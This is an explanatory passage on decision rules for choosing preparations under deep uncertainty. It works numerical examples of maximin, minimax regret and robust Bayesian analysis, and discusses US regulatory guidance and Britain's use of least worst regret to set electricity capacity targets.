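# Minimax regret, robust decision making, info-gap analysis and real options for preparing against unknown hazards

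## Choosing preparations when probabilities are unknown

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among actions when their results depend on facts the chooser does not yet know. In its most familiar method, an analyst assigns a probability to each possible outcome. This works well for house fires and road accidents, which have long records, but much less well for a government preparing for a virus that no laboratory has made yet.

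Analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" when decision makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of outcomes or the model that produces them. In climate economics, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) applies the term when nobody can assign a particular probability distribution across models, scenarios or parameter values. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) give "ambiguity" and "Knightian uncertainty" as synonyms.

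Since about 1950, researchers have developed several methods for choosing when probabilities are unknown. A planner using minimax regret compares each action with the one that would have been best in hindsight. In robust decision making, developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts run plans through many simulated futures to find the conditions under which each plan fails. Info-gap analysis measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a plan stops meeting a stated requirement. Real options analysis values a right, bought now, to take or decline a further step later.

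### Generic preparedness and technology-specific bets

Preparedness money can fund generic measures or technology-specific bets. Generic measures, such as spare hospital beds, stocks of masks and staff whom a ministry can move at short notice, give partial protection against many dangers. A technology-specific bet, such as a vaccine matched to a single virus, protects strongly against one named danger and little or not at all against others.

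A preparation is generic only across some family of hazards. Masks help against many respiratory infections but do nothing for a city whose water plant has lost its control software. A ministry that buys hospital capacity and believes it has covered everything is still making a bet, though a broad one, that the hazard will be one that hospitals can help with.

The contrast matters most for a hazard that no one has listed among the possibilities being compared, which *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) calls a "residual state". The paper discusses an argument by the economists Grant and Quiggin, who contrast "safe options" with options "subject to unfavorable surprises". If most surprises are unpleasant, they reason, an analysis confined to known risks will make the exposed option look better than it is. Technology-specific bets fit this pattern imperfectly,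 because buying a vaccine does not usually cause some other disaster. If another disaster comes, though, the government is unprotected against it and has already spent the money on the vaccine.

### A worked example

Suppose a government faces two named dangers, A and B, and knows that something else might happen instead. At most one danger occurs. Any danger does 100 units of damage if the government has not prepared for it. The unit can be anything, as long as costs are measured in it too.

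Generic preparedness (G) costs 15 and halves the damage from any danger. A bet on danger A or danger B costs 10 and removes 90% of the damage from that danger. Making both bets (AB) costs 20.

In decision theory, these options and doing nothing are called actions. A state of the world is one complete way things might turn out, as listed by the analyst, and the example has four. Each cell in the table gives the total loss, the price of the action plus any damage that still occurs.

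| Action | Danger A | Danger B | Unlisted hazard | No danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| G | 65 | 65 | 65 | 15 |
| Bet on A | 20 | 110 | 110 | 10 |
| Bet on B | 110 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| AB | 30 | 30 | 120 | 20 |

If danger A arrives, a government that chose G has spent 15 on preparation and suffers 50 in damage, for a total of 65. A government that prepared only for A has spent 10 and suffers 10, for a total of 20. If B arrives instead, that second government has still spent 10 but suffers the full 100, for a total of 110.

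All these numbers are invented, and the 65 in the third column is the most doubtful. It rests on the assumption that generic measures work as well against a danger nobody has imagined as against familiar ones, which no exercise or trial can check in advance. The third column also fits the theory imperfectly, because Dominitz and Manski stress that a decision maker must specify the list of states beforehand, so the theory covers "known unknowns" and not "unknown unknowns". Here the unlisted hazard is a placeholder for everything the list leaves out.

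The first step in using such a table is to eliminate dominated actions. An action is dominated if some other action does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect dominance. For example, a second generic programme that also halved all damage but cost 20 would lose 70, 70, 70 and 20. G does better in every column, so the second programme is the worse choice whatever the probabilities are.

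That step eliminates none of the actions in the table above. Doing nothing is cheapest if no danger comes, each single bet is cheapest against its own danger, and G is cheapest against the unlisted hazard. AB is never the cheapest, but it survives because every other action does worse than AB against at least one of A and B. The hard part of decision making under uncertainty is choosing among the actions that survive. Dominitz and Manski argue that there are reasonable procedures for making this choice but no single best one.

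The list of states can eliminate an action before the analyst applies any decision procedure. If the list is too short, the analyst wrongly rejects actions as dominated, and if it is too long, the analyst wrongly keeps them. Suppose ministers are certain that either A or B will strike, so that only the first two columns remain. AB loses 30 in both and G loses 65 in both, so the ministers reject G, generic preparedness, as dominated solely because they are certain of their list.

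### What faster science does to the table

Each newly named danger adds a column to the table and another bet for a government that relies on specific protection. With n named dangers, a full set of bets costs 10n, and the total loss when one of those dangers strikes is 10n + 10. The loss under G stays at 65. With five bets the loss from a named danger is 60, so G does not dominate them. With six it is 70, and six bets also do worse than G against an unlisted hazard and in a quiet year. G therefore dominates a full set of bets once there are six or more named dangers. The government can still buy some of the bets, but it must then choose which dangers to leave uncovered, which seems hard to do without some view of which are more likely.

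Science can also favour specific preparation. If research cuts the price of a bet from 10 to 5, full coverage remains affordable for up to ten named dangers. Research can also name a hazard that would otherwise have arrived unlisted, so that a cheap bet nearly removes a danger that only G could have softened. Whether faster science favours generic or specific preparation therefore depends on whether named dangers multiply faster than protection against them gets cheaper, and on how many dangers science creates before anyone has named them.

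The people who would have to forecast those quantities disagree profoundly. Dominitz and Manski (May 2026 version) write that artificial general intelligence is attracting enormous attention and resources, and that some commentators expect it to provide answers to cancer and climate change while others warn of human extinction. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, writes that after seventy-five years of unprecedented growth in human activity, experts and decision makers are "sure to be surprised", and that relying on predictions in analysis can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions.

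### Why expected value stalls

An action's expected loss is the sum of its losses in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. An analyst who knows the probabilities computes the expected loss of every action and recommends the action with the lowest.

With invented probabilities of 20% for danger A, 20% for danger B, 10% for an unlisted hazard and 50% for no danger, the expected loss of AB is 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 120 + 0.5 × 20 = 34. The expected loss is 40 for G, 42 for either single bet and 50 for doing nothing, so the government should buy both bets.

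If the overall chance of a danger stays at 50% but is now split into 10% for A, 10% for B and 30% for an unlisted hazard, G's expected loss is still 40, since it works equally well against everything. AB's rises to 52, making it the worst of the five choices. With A and B equally likely and the overall chance of danger held at 50%, G replaces AB as the recommended choice when the probability of an unlisted hazard passes one in six. If the overall chance of danger is only 10%, doing nothing is best, with an expected loss of 10, because even the cheapest measure costs that much by itself.

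The arithmetic is easy, but the answer depends on whether the chance of something nobody has thought of is closer to 10% or 30%, and no record of past events could show which is right. Adding this probability late in the analysis is also difficult. Probabilities must sum to one, as Dominitz and Manski note, so an analyst who adds states to the list has to take probability away from the states already on it, even if the analyst has learned nothing new about them.

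*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes sensitivity analysis as the most common response to deep uncertainty. The analyst changes the model, scenario or parameter value and checks whether the conclusion still holds. Here it does not, which is useful to know but doesn't tell a minister what to buy.

A more elaborate response is to put weights on the rival sets of probabilities. In a model by the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, the decision maker combines the expected outcome under each set with a belief about how likely that set is to be right, and also accounts for how averse they are to being unsure. With the two sets of invented probabilities above, a government with no such aversion would buy both bets only if it gave the first set more than two-thirds of the weight. The government still lacks a number it needs, which is now the weight to give each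 set.

### Circular A-4 and its critic

US government guidance also covers cases where the science is too uncertain to assign probabilities. Federal agencies must submit significant regulations to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for approval, with an analysis of costs and benefits. Under OMB's 2003 instructions for this analysis, Circular A-4, an agency that can't assign probabilities may "present discrete alternative scenarios without assessing the relative likelihood of each scenario quantitatively". It might add any information that helps to judge qualitatively which scenario is most likely. If the uncertainty matters to the conclusion, the agency should consider more research before making the rule. OMB says more information is especially valuable when a decision involves irreversible or large upfront investments.

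In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, the legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022) objected that OMB asks for scenarios but gives no guidance on how to construct them or what to do with the results. The circular concerns regulations, not stockpiles, but the loss table is a fair test of his objection. An agency could comply fully with the passage by printing the table, noting that danger A looks somewhat more likely than danger B, and calling for further study, all without ranking any two rows.

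On scenarios, Farber points to practices developed since 2003, such as pooling experts' independent judgements and reading the same data under alternative assumptions. Farber also suggests that agencies standardise their scenarios where they can, to save effort and make results comparable. But if a shared list omits a hazard, every agency's analysis will omit it too.

Farber concedes that decision science offers no consensus on how to choose, and complains that it has too many methods. Farber still gives two reasons to use formal tools rather than rely on judgement alone. People judge badly when a scenario lies far outside their experience, and the economists who review regulations are more likely to accept a proposal written in the language of economics. The second reason is tactical and does not make the methods more valid. The first is stronger, though a formula applied to a poor list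 of scenarios will miss whatever the list's author overlooked.

OMB's revised *Circular A-4* (2023) barred agencies from leaving out an effect merely because its estimate was highly uncertain. In January 2025, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text, which contains the passage that Farber criticised. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the draft revision, confirms in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that the older version is official guidance again, and judges that it is still useful, though less than it could be.

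Farber had also drafted a replacement, which appears in Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022). Under it, an agency would state that it cannot quantify the likelihood of an outcome, explain why the outcome matters to the decision, summarise the credible evidence and evaluate the impacts by generally accepted methods. It would then consider formal techniques such as robust decision making and alpha-maximin, a weighted rule. Farber adapted the framework from rules for environmental impact statements because agencies and courts already know how to apply them.

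Under one clause in the draft, catastrophic outcomes count even when their likelihood is low, provided that the analysis is supported by credible scientific evidence and "is not based on pure conjecture". This condition is sensible for a named danger such as the collapse of an ice sheet, but it rules out almost any unlisted hazard, because a danger that no one has named has no scientific literature. An agency that followed the clause strictly might delete the third column of the loss table, which would remove most of the case for G.

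### Rules that need no probabilities

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in a 1950 book, is the oldest of the rules that do not use probabilities. The planner picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst losses are 100 for doing nothing, 65 for G, 110 for either single bet and 120 for AB, so maximin selects G. Without the unlisted hazard, the worst loss for AB would fall from 120 to 30, and maximin would select AB.

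Farber calls maximin "a blunt tool", particularly where precaution is expensive. If G in the table cost 49 instead of 15, it would lose 99 whichever danger arrived and 49 if none did. Maximin would still rank it above doing nothing, because 99 is less than 100. The government would spend 49 in every quiet year to be better off by 1 in a disaster. Yet according to Farber, even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, has come to endorse maximin for some catastrophic risks, with guardrails.

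A serious argument supports giving bad cases extra weight. In a classic experiment, people choose between an urn with half red and half blue balls and one with the two colours in unknown proportions. Most prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour they must back, which no single belief about the unknown urn can justify. Farber defends this preference outside the laboratory, though it looks like a mistake inside it, where the subjects know exactly what could happen. Someone who holds two models with completely different implications does not understand the process at all, and the truth may differ from both models, just as the urn may also contain green balls. An unlisted hazard is like a green ball, and a government that distrusts bets on A and B partly for this reason is not being irrational.

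Alpha-maximin (Farber writes α-maxmin) considers both the worst and best cases. The planner chooses a number α between 0 and 1 to express pessimism, scores each action as α times its worst loss plus (1 − α) times its best loss, and picks the action with the lowest score. At α = 1 the rule becomes maximin. Farber gives an example in which two models of the same decision produce expected harms of $1 billion and $10 billion, and the planner cannot tell which model is right. For a risk-neutral planner who sets α at 0.7, the score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1, or $7.3 billion.

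Farber likes the rule because it reduces to three questions that a politician can answer in public. What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider? What is the worst? How optimistic or pessimistic should the government be in balancing them? In the worked example the answers produce these scores:

| Action | Score with all four states | Score without the unlisted hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100α | 100α |
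| G | 15 + 50α | 15 + 50α |
| Bet on A or bet on B | 10 + 100α | 10 + 100α |
| AB | 20 + 100α | 20 + 10α |

With all four states on the list, doing nothing is the best choice for α below 0.3 and G is best above it. Without the unlisted hazard, doing nothing is best for α below about 0.22 and AB is best above it, while G is never best. The exact value of α therefore hardly matters for a government of middling or greater pessimism. Its choice depends on Farber's second question, which worst case is plausible enough to consider, and judging plausibility reintroduces a judgement about likelihood.

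Alpha-maximin has a second weakness. A single bet does not have the best score at any α, because its price adds 10 to both the best loss and the worst. Its only benefit is holding the loss to 20 if its own danger occurs, and alpha-maximin leaves out that figure because it is neither the best nor the worst in its row. Farber describes a variant that also counts the expected value of the better-understood outcomes in between, but this requires probabilities for those outcomes, which a government facing A and B does not have.

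In a 1951 review of Wald's book, the statistician Leonard Savage objected to the pessimism of looking only at worst cases and proposed measuring regret instead. Regret is the loss from an action in a given state minus the loss from the best action available in that state. If danger A arrives, G loses 65 and the best available action, the bet on A, loses 20, so the regret of G is 45. The minimax regret rule picks the action whose largest regret across all states is smallest. People sometimes confuse it with maximin, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out that the two rules yield the same choice only in special cases. A state in which every action turns out almost equally badly can decide a maximin comparison, but it adds very little to the regret of any action because no choice would have helped much.

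## British electricity capacity: minimax regret in yearly use

Since 2014 Britain has used Savage's rule, under the name "least worst regret", to decide how much electricity capacity to pay for each winter. The government commits money up to four years before anyone knows how cold the winter will be, how much demand will have grown or how many power stations will be out of order. This is still easier than preparing for an unknown virus, because the planners know what a shortage is, have decades of weather records and can express every outcome in pounds. Most of their difficulties have come from the rule itself.

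The capacity market pays the owners of power stations, batteries and other sources to be available when supplies are tight. Most of the capacity for a given winter comes from an auction about four years ahead, called T-4, and a smaller auction about a year ahead, called T-1, fills the gaps. Energy UK (2026), the industry's trade association, explains that the last unit of capacity needed to meet the target sets the price, which consumers pay. Consumers pay for idle plant every year if the target is too high and may face blackouts in a bad winter if it is too low.

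The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, recommends the targets each spring. A four-member Panel of Technical Experts checks the analysis, and a minister decides in July. The targets can still change before the auctions. In early 2026, for example, the energy department raised the T-1 target for the coming winter by 0.5 gigawatts (GW), to 6.3 GW, on NESO's advice (DESNZ, 2026).

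### Where the three-hour standard comes from

British regulations set a reliability standard of 3 hours of "loss of load expectation" a year. This is the number of hours in which supply falls short of demand, averaged over many simulated winters. Homes do not necessarily lose power in those hours. Under the British definition, a shortage begins when the operator has to take special measures to avoid or limit disconnections, while the usual European definition counts only the disconnections (Panel of Technical Experts, 2026).

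The standard is closely related to two prices. The value of lost load, £17,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh), is an estimate of what consumers lose when they go without a megawatt-hour they wanted. The cost of new entry, £49,000 per megawatt (MW) a year, is the payment that a new plant needs to be worth building. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the formula that combines them:

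C_i(x) = £17,000 × EEU_i(x) + £49,000 × x

Here C_i(x) is the total cost in scenario i of securing x megawatts, and EEU_i(x) is the "expected energy unserved", the number of megawatt-hours that consumers would want but not get.

An extra megawatt of capacity supplies one more megawatt-hour in each hour of shortage. With h expected hours of shortage, the extra megawatt is worth £17,000 × h to consumers, which exceeds its £49,000 cost when h is more than about 2.9. A planner who knew which scenario was coming would therefore keep buying until the expected shortage fell to about three hours.

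### A small regret calculation

NESO needs a rule because it does not know which scenario will occur. Suppose there are only two scenarios, one mild and one severe, and three possible capacity targets of 46, 48 and 50 GW. Unserved energy at these targets would be 4, 1 and 0.25 gigawatt-hours in the mild scenario, and 64, 16 and 4 gigawatt-hours in the severe one. A gigawatt of capacity costs £49 million a year, and a gigawatt-hour of unserved energy costs £17 million. The table gives the resulting costs in millions of pounds, leaving out the cost of the first 46 GW because every target includes it.

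| Target | Cost if mild | Cost if severe | Regret if mild | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 GW | 68 | 1,088 | 0 | 824 | 824 |
| 48 GW | 115 | 370 | 47 | 106 | 106 |
| 50 GW | 200 | 264 | 132 | 0 | 132 |

With a target of 48 GW, for example, the government pays £98 million for the extra 2 GW. In the severe scenario, consumers also lose 16 × £17 million = £272 million, which brings the total to £370 million. The best target for that scenario costs £264 million, so the regret is £106 million. The minimax regret choice is 48 GW because its largest regret is the smallest of the three targets.

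Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, a comparison of decision methods written for NESO, write the regret of option i in scenario j as

r_ij = c_ij − min_i′ c_i′j

where c_ij is the cost of that option in that scenario and the minimum runs over all the options i′ with the scenario held fixed. The direction matters. The study's own prose describes the minimum as running across scenarios for a single option, which would compare 48 GW in a severe winter with 48 GW in a mild one. That difference measures the weather, and no choice of target could have avoided it.

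If the planner can choose any target, and unserved energy halves with each extra gigawatt as it does in these figures, the minimax regret choice is about 48.4 GW, with a regret of about £62 million in both scenarios. The rule uses no probabilities, but a planner who minimised expected cost would also choose 48.4 GW if the severe scenario had a probability of about 29%. Anderson and Zachary cite a general result by Shapiro and Kleywegt that some set of probabilities always reproduces the minimax choice when the choice is continuous and the costs are suitably curved. Planners who use the rule avoid stating those probabilities. This is useful in the public sector, where targets and projects make money for particular firms and a fixed procedure protects officials from accusations of favouritism.

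### Two scenarios out of nineteen

Adding any number of scenarios between the mild and the severe one leaves the answer at 48.4 GW. Making the severe scenario worse, so that its best target is 51 GW instead of 50, raises the answer to 49.1 GW and adds about £35 million a year to the bill.

Anderson and Zachary prove that this is typical. When a planner chooses a single quantity by minimax regret and the regret curves have the usual bowl shape, at most two scenarios determine the answer. For n quantities, the limit is n + 1. They tested this on the 2015 report by National Grid, NESO's predecessor, which used five core scenarios and fourteen variations on them to recommend capacity for the winter of 2019–20. The rule gave 47.8 GW, and it gave the same figure when applied to only the most optimistic and most pessimistic of the nineteen scenarios. Both were variations, so the five core scenarios,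 which described how the whole electricity system might develop, had no effect on the result.

The planners avoided saying how likely each scenario was, but they still had to decide which scenarios were too extreme to include, and this is also a judgement about likelihood, made less openly. For this reason, Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), in *CSNP*, a note accompanying the study by Palmer and colleagues, call the rule's objectivity "illusory". They add that planners might well choose the two extremes to get a reasonable-looking answer.

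The limit of n + 1 no longer applies when choosing among whole projects, but the result can depend just as heavily on which scenarios are listed. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, with three projects and five scenarios, removing any one scenario changes which projects the rule selects.

British officials have known about the problem for years. The Panel of Technical Experts' *PTE Report 2017* (2017) has a section on Wilson and Zachary's assessment of the rule, and National Grid ran extensive sensitivity tests that year, which its recommendation survived. In 2021 the panel was still worried about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. NESO, which draws up the list, also has an interest in the answer. The panel observes in its 2026 report that a blackout would damage NESO's reputation, while NESO bears none of the cost of buying too much. The panel has seen no evidence that NESO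 has substantially exploited this position.

### The 0.4 GW premium

The Panel of Technical Experts (2024) warned that a recommended T-1 target of 6.8 GW might be criticised as increasingly risk averse. A year later, NESO judged the minimax regret result for the T-1 auction too low and added a "risk premium" of 0.4 GW, bringing its recommendation to 5.8 GW (Panel of Technical Experts, 2025).

NESO did the same in 2026. For the winter of 2027–28, one year ahead, it recommended 5.0 GW, made up of the 4.6 GW given by the rule and the 0.4 GW premium. For 2030–31, four years ahead, it recommended 41.4 GW. The energy minister accepted both figures in July. In *Security of Electricity Supply*, a letter to NESO's chief executive, Shanks (2026) set aside 0.5 GW of the 41.4 GW for the later T-1 auction, leaving 40.9 GW to buy in March 2027.

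The premium became necessary because NESO changed how it represents uncertainty. It used to put different assumptions about demand into separate scenarios, but now gives many of them probability distributions and samples from these within a single central forecast. This leaves fewer and less varied scenarios for the regret calculation. The Panel of Technical Experts attributes the premium to this change. As Anderson and Zachary's analysis would suggest, the rule now leads to a lower recommended capacity, even though the winters Britain may face are the same as before.

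The 41.4 GW also includes 2 GW to cover companies that win contracts at the T-4 auction and then fail to deliver. NESO added this amount because the shortfall had averaged 1.8 GW over the past five years and 2.1 GW over the past three. Anyone can check the 2 GW against future deliveries. It has much better support than the 0.4 GW, which is justified only on the grounds that it restores the level of caution in earlier recommendations.

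The panel accepts the premium on that ground. It has no authority to say how much risk the government should take, so it asks whether a recommendation is consistent with the targets that ministers have approved since 2014. Those targets have been safer than the three-hour standard because planners applied the standard under cautious assumptions, and three official reviews found the policy cost-effective, so the premium passes this test. But if ministers always buy more security than the standard requires, the standard does not describe what they want, and planners cannot use it to calculate how large a premium should be. The panel therefore asks the government to reconsider the standard and the two prices behind it, both more than ten years old. It also wants future premiums to follow from clear criteria, perhaps based on quantiles of the simulated outcomes. For example, a planner might buy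 enough capacity to avoid a serious shortage in 95% of simulated winters.

The sums are small by the standards of the electricity system. *Final auction parameters, T-1 and T-4 Capacity Market auctions* (2026) still puts the official cost of new entry at £49 per kilowatt a year, at which 0.4 GW costs about £20 million a year. The 2026 auctions cleared at £5 per kilowatt for T-1 and £27.10 for T-4, according to Energy UK. At £5, the same 0.4 GW would cost £2 million, though buying more can also raise the price of all the other capacity in the auction.

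These prices suggest that the ministers' caution may be less extravagant than it looks. If capacity costs £27.10 per kilowatt, the calculated acceptable shortage falls from 2.9 hours to 1.6 hours. This is only suggestive, since an existing power station can accept a lower payment than a new one would need. But it shows how much an old price can affect the result of a rule that seems to require no difficult judgements.

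The list of states may still be missing the worst case. The panel thinks the greatest risk of a long shortage comes from several dark, windless spells in the same winter, and it doubts that 34 years of weather records are enough to model the largest risks.

### Minimax regret on the loss table

The same procedure works on the table for dangers A and B. The lowest loss is 20 if A arrives, 20 if B arrives, 65 for an unlisted hazard and 0 in a quiet year. Subtracting each of these from the losses in its column gives the regrets.

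| Action | Danger A | Danger B | Unlisted hazard | No danger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 80 | 35 | 0 | 80 |
| G | 45 | 45 | 0 | 15 | 45 |
| Bet on A | 0 | 90 | 45 | 10 | 90 |
| Bet on B | 90 | 0 | 45 | 10 | 90 |
| AB | 10 | 10 | 55 | 20 | 55 |

Generic preparedness is the minimax-regret choice. Its largest regret is 45, which occurs when A or B arrives and a specific bet would have worked far better than half-measures. AB's largest regret is 55, which occurs when 20 has been spent on two bets that do nothing against the hazard that arrives.

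Maximin also selected G, but the two rules can differ when protection is expensive. Maximin would choose G over doing nothing even if G cost 49 and left the planner only 1 better off in a disaster. If these are the only two options, doing nothing has a largest regret of 1 and G has a largest regret of 49, so a planner using minimax regret would do nothing. Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under the rule based only on worst costs. The advantage is modest and the test is artificial, but the result supports Savage's reason for measuring regret.

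G's advantage over AB depends heavily on the most doubtful number in the loss table. G beats AB only if it prevents more than 40% of the damage from a hazard that nobody has imagined, and the example assumes 50%. If generic measures did less against an unlisted hazard, the best available loss in that column would rise and AB's regret there would fall.

Without the unlisted hazard, AB's largest regret drops to 20 while G's stays at 45, so AB is the minimax regret choice. Minimax regret either includes a hazard fully or leaves it out, though a 2026 proposal would allow weights in between. The unlisted hazard therefore has the same effect on the choice whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in three. The quiet year would have no influence even at a probability of 99%, because no regret in that column is larger than 20.

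### An option that nobody picks

Suppose a supplier now offers the government a new defence against danger A. It costs 3 and removes 98% of the damage, but the contract forbids the government from buying any other protection. The losses are 5 if A arrives, 103 if B or an unlisted hazard arrives, and 3 in a quiet year.

Under minimax regret, the government has no reason to accept the offer, because the exclusive bet leaves the country open to B and so has a largest regret of 83. But the offer lowers the best available loss against danger A from 20 to 5, which adds 15 to every other action's regret against A. G's largest regret rises from 45 to 60. AB's regret against A rises from 10 to 25, but its largest regret is still the 55 from the unlisted hazard, so AB replaces G as the minimax regret choice.

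So the government switches from generic preparedness (G) to a pair of specific measures (AB) because of an option it rejects. The costs of G and AB, and the damage that would remain under each, have not changed. Any new option that loses less than 10 if A arrives would have the same effect, provided that it is no better than G against unlisted hazards and is not itself chosen.

Minimax regret violates what decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option can change the decision only if the new option is chosen. The violation also lets pairwise comparisons run in a circle. If the government compares only G and AB, G wins, with a largest regret of 35 against 55. AB beats the exclusive bet by 25 to 73, and the exclusive bet beats G by 38 to 60. Officials who compared the options two at a time could therefore arrive at any of the three,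 depending on the order.

Anderson and Zachary show that an interested party can exploit this. If an option is strictly the cheapest in at least one scenario, someone who is allowed to add another option with suitably chosen costs can always make the first one win. The danger is greatest when firms propose the projects that a planner chooses from. British network planning has this form, since NESO's predecessor used least worst regret to decide each year which transmission grid reinforcements should go ahead. The capacity target is harder to manipulate this way because the options are numbers of megawatts, and nobody can invent a new one.

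Splitting a decision between departments can also change the result. Another of Anderson and Zachary's examples has two identical projects whose costs and benefits do not affect each other. Going ahead with one brings a regret of 3 in the first scenario, where it proves useless, and skipping it brings a regret of 4 in the second, where it was needed. If two departments each consider one project, both will approve, since 3 is less than 4. A treasury that considers the projects together will fund only one, because the maximum regret is 4 for funding one, 6 for both and 8 for neither. This is awkward for preparedness, because the health ministry and the ministry for digital infrastructure usually prepare separate budgets.

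### Savage's theorem and Stoye's axioms

Critics have pointed to this dependence on irrelevant options since Savage's paper of 1951. In 1954 Savage published the theorem that critics now use against minimax regret. It shows that anyone who meets certain axioms, or basic requirements of rational choice, acts as if they had a probability for every state and maximised expected utility. A rule that implies no probabilities, such as minimax regret, which Savage had proposed earlier, must therefore break at least one of these axioms in some situation. Savage's theorem also requires infinitely many states, and several later versions assume that the chooser can rank lotteries between actions, such as building a power station with a probability of one half.

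Other theorists looked for axioms that would support regret instead. The mathematician John Milnor began this work in 1951, and the economist Jörg Stoye found a set of eight axioms in 2011 that only minimax regret satisfies. Anderson and Zachary describe two of them, which keep limited forms of independence:

- When every option has the same outcome whichever scenario occurs, adding an option cannot change the decision unless the new option is chosen.
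- Adding an option that is never better than the best existing one, in any scenario, cannot change the decision unless the new option is chosen.

The exclusive bet can change the decision because it beats every existing option when danger A arrives. Anyone who accepts Stoye's axioms accepts that missing such an opportunity is a legitimate reason to choose differently. An official who expects a public inquiry might agree, since the inquiry will ask why the government refused an almost perfect defence against the danger that struck. It is harder to see why the public should care, because if danger A arrives, a country that chose G loses 65 whether or not the bet was on offer.

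Anderson and Zachary prove that a planner who scores options by any continuous, non-decreasing function of their regrets can respect independence of irrelevant alternatives only by minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Changing how regrets are scored therefore cannot achieve independence without bringing back probabilities.

They suggest measuring regret against the median option in each scenario instead of the best one, since a single extreme option moves the median less. This may make manipulation harder, but it does not help in the worked example. With the original five actions, G wins under the median version by 5 to 10. After the exclusive bet is added, AB wins by 13.5 to 17.5.

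They also suggest using a little information about likelihood. A planner might say only that each extreme scenario is less probable than the core scenario it modifies, and then guard against the worst probabilities that satisfy this condition. More scenarios then influence the answer, and nobody has to specify exact probabilities.

### NESO's search for a replacement

In late 2024 NESO commissioned a comparison of methods for planning the transmission network, a separate task from setting the capacity target. The project ran from November to January and cost £90,000, according to NESO's *CSNP Decision Making Tool* (CSNP stands for Centralised Strategic Network Plan). NESO said it was reconsidering least worst regret because it considered the rule too risk-averse for a period that called for building ahead of demand, and because it was moving to a single planned pathway for the near term.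 With only one scenario, minimising the largest regret just means choosing the cheapest option.

In the same winter, NESO was looking for a less cautious rule than minimax regret for its network, and a few months later it found minimax regret not cautious enough for its capacity target. These positions are consistent because how cautious minimax regret is depends on which scenarios the planner lists.

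Palmer and colleagues, from the consultancy Frazer-Nash and the University of Edinburgh, first sorted a wide range of methods by strengths and weaknesses. Four went forward to a detailed comparison:

- least worst regret
- info-gap analysis
- robust Bayesian analysis
- stochastic optimisation, which puts random variables with known distributions into the model and searches for the best plan

Robust decision making and real options analysis did not make the shortlist. The study found that both had merits but were complex and difficult to communicate. The consultants then scored the four shortlisted methods from 1 to 5 on sixteen criteria. Robust Bayesian analysis came first and least worst regret second.

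A Bayesian planner minimises expected cost, Σ p_j c_ij, where p_j is the probability of scenario j. Minimising expected regret leads to the same choice, because regret subtracts the same benchmark from every option's cost in a given scenario. In the robust version, the planner repeats the calculation with many sets of probabilities and looks for an option that is best, or close to best, under every plausible set.

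On the loss table, with the chance of some danger at 50% and A and B equally likely, G overtakes AB once the chance of an unlisted hazard passes one in six, as before. The robust version also shows how much worse the wrong choice could be. If the chance of an unlisted hazard could be anything from 0 to 50%, G's expected loss is at most 15 above AB's, while AB's can be 30 above G's. Ministers who cannot agree on any figure therefore have some reason to prefer G, and those who agree only that the chance is above one in six have a conclusive reason. Adding the exclusive bet does not affect this comparison, because the expected losses of G and AB stay the same. But the exclusive bet would be the best choice if the chance of an unlisted hazard were between about 9% and 23%, which minimax regret does not show.

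The study tested the method on anonymised network data with five possible reinforcements, hence 32 combinations, and four scenarios. Least worst regret and robust Bayesian analysis both selected all five reinforcements, and the Bayesian analysis found that combination cheapest in 99.4% of the sets of probabilities tested. The researchers then added £10 million, or 0.04%, to the cost of building all five in one scenario. Both methods now dropped one reinforcement, but the Bayesian analysis also showed that the new choice was best in only 57% of the sets. The analysts could trace this disagreement between sets to a single scenario. If they believed that its probability was above 40%, the new choice was best in 84% of the remaining sets.

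The methods agreed on the recommendation in both examples, so the examples are evidence that robust Bayesian analysis explains a decision better, but not that it leads to better decisions. The 57% is a share of the probability sets that the analysts tried, yet the study labels such percentages "confidence" and suggests telling the public, for instance, that there is 90% confidence in an option being the best. That reading treats all the sets as equally believable, which is a strong assumption for people who have said they do not know the probabilities.

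The ranking also has weaknesses. NESO staff returned seven survey forms to help set the weights, which came out at 19% for how easily people could explain a method and 9% for how well it handles uncertainty. A ministry preparing for unknown hazards might reverse those two weights. The Edinburgh group reviewed the comparison separately and agreed with it, but Zachary, a member of that group, also co-wrote the main critique of least worst regret.

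Dent and colleagues argue more from principle that Savage's theorem makes Bayesian analysis the only rational approach, provided that planners test it against different scenarios, probabilities and costs. They reject a weighted form of least worst regret, which others had proposed to NESO, because its weights can't be interpreted as probabilities. In the capacity calculation, reducing an extreme scenario's weight changes nothing until the weight is low enough for the scenario to drop out and another extreme scenario takes its place.

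They also explain that they did not recommend the methods designed for deep uncertainty because those methods suit problems with many branching futures and many possible unforeseen events. They judge that the future of the grid is well enough understood, and the possible decisions clear enough, for planners to work with explicit probabilities. A government choosing between G and AB cannot assume this, because it most needs the probability of a hazard that it cannot describe.

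## US terrorism insurance: robust decision making when attack odds are unknown

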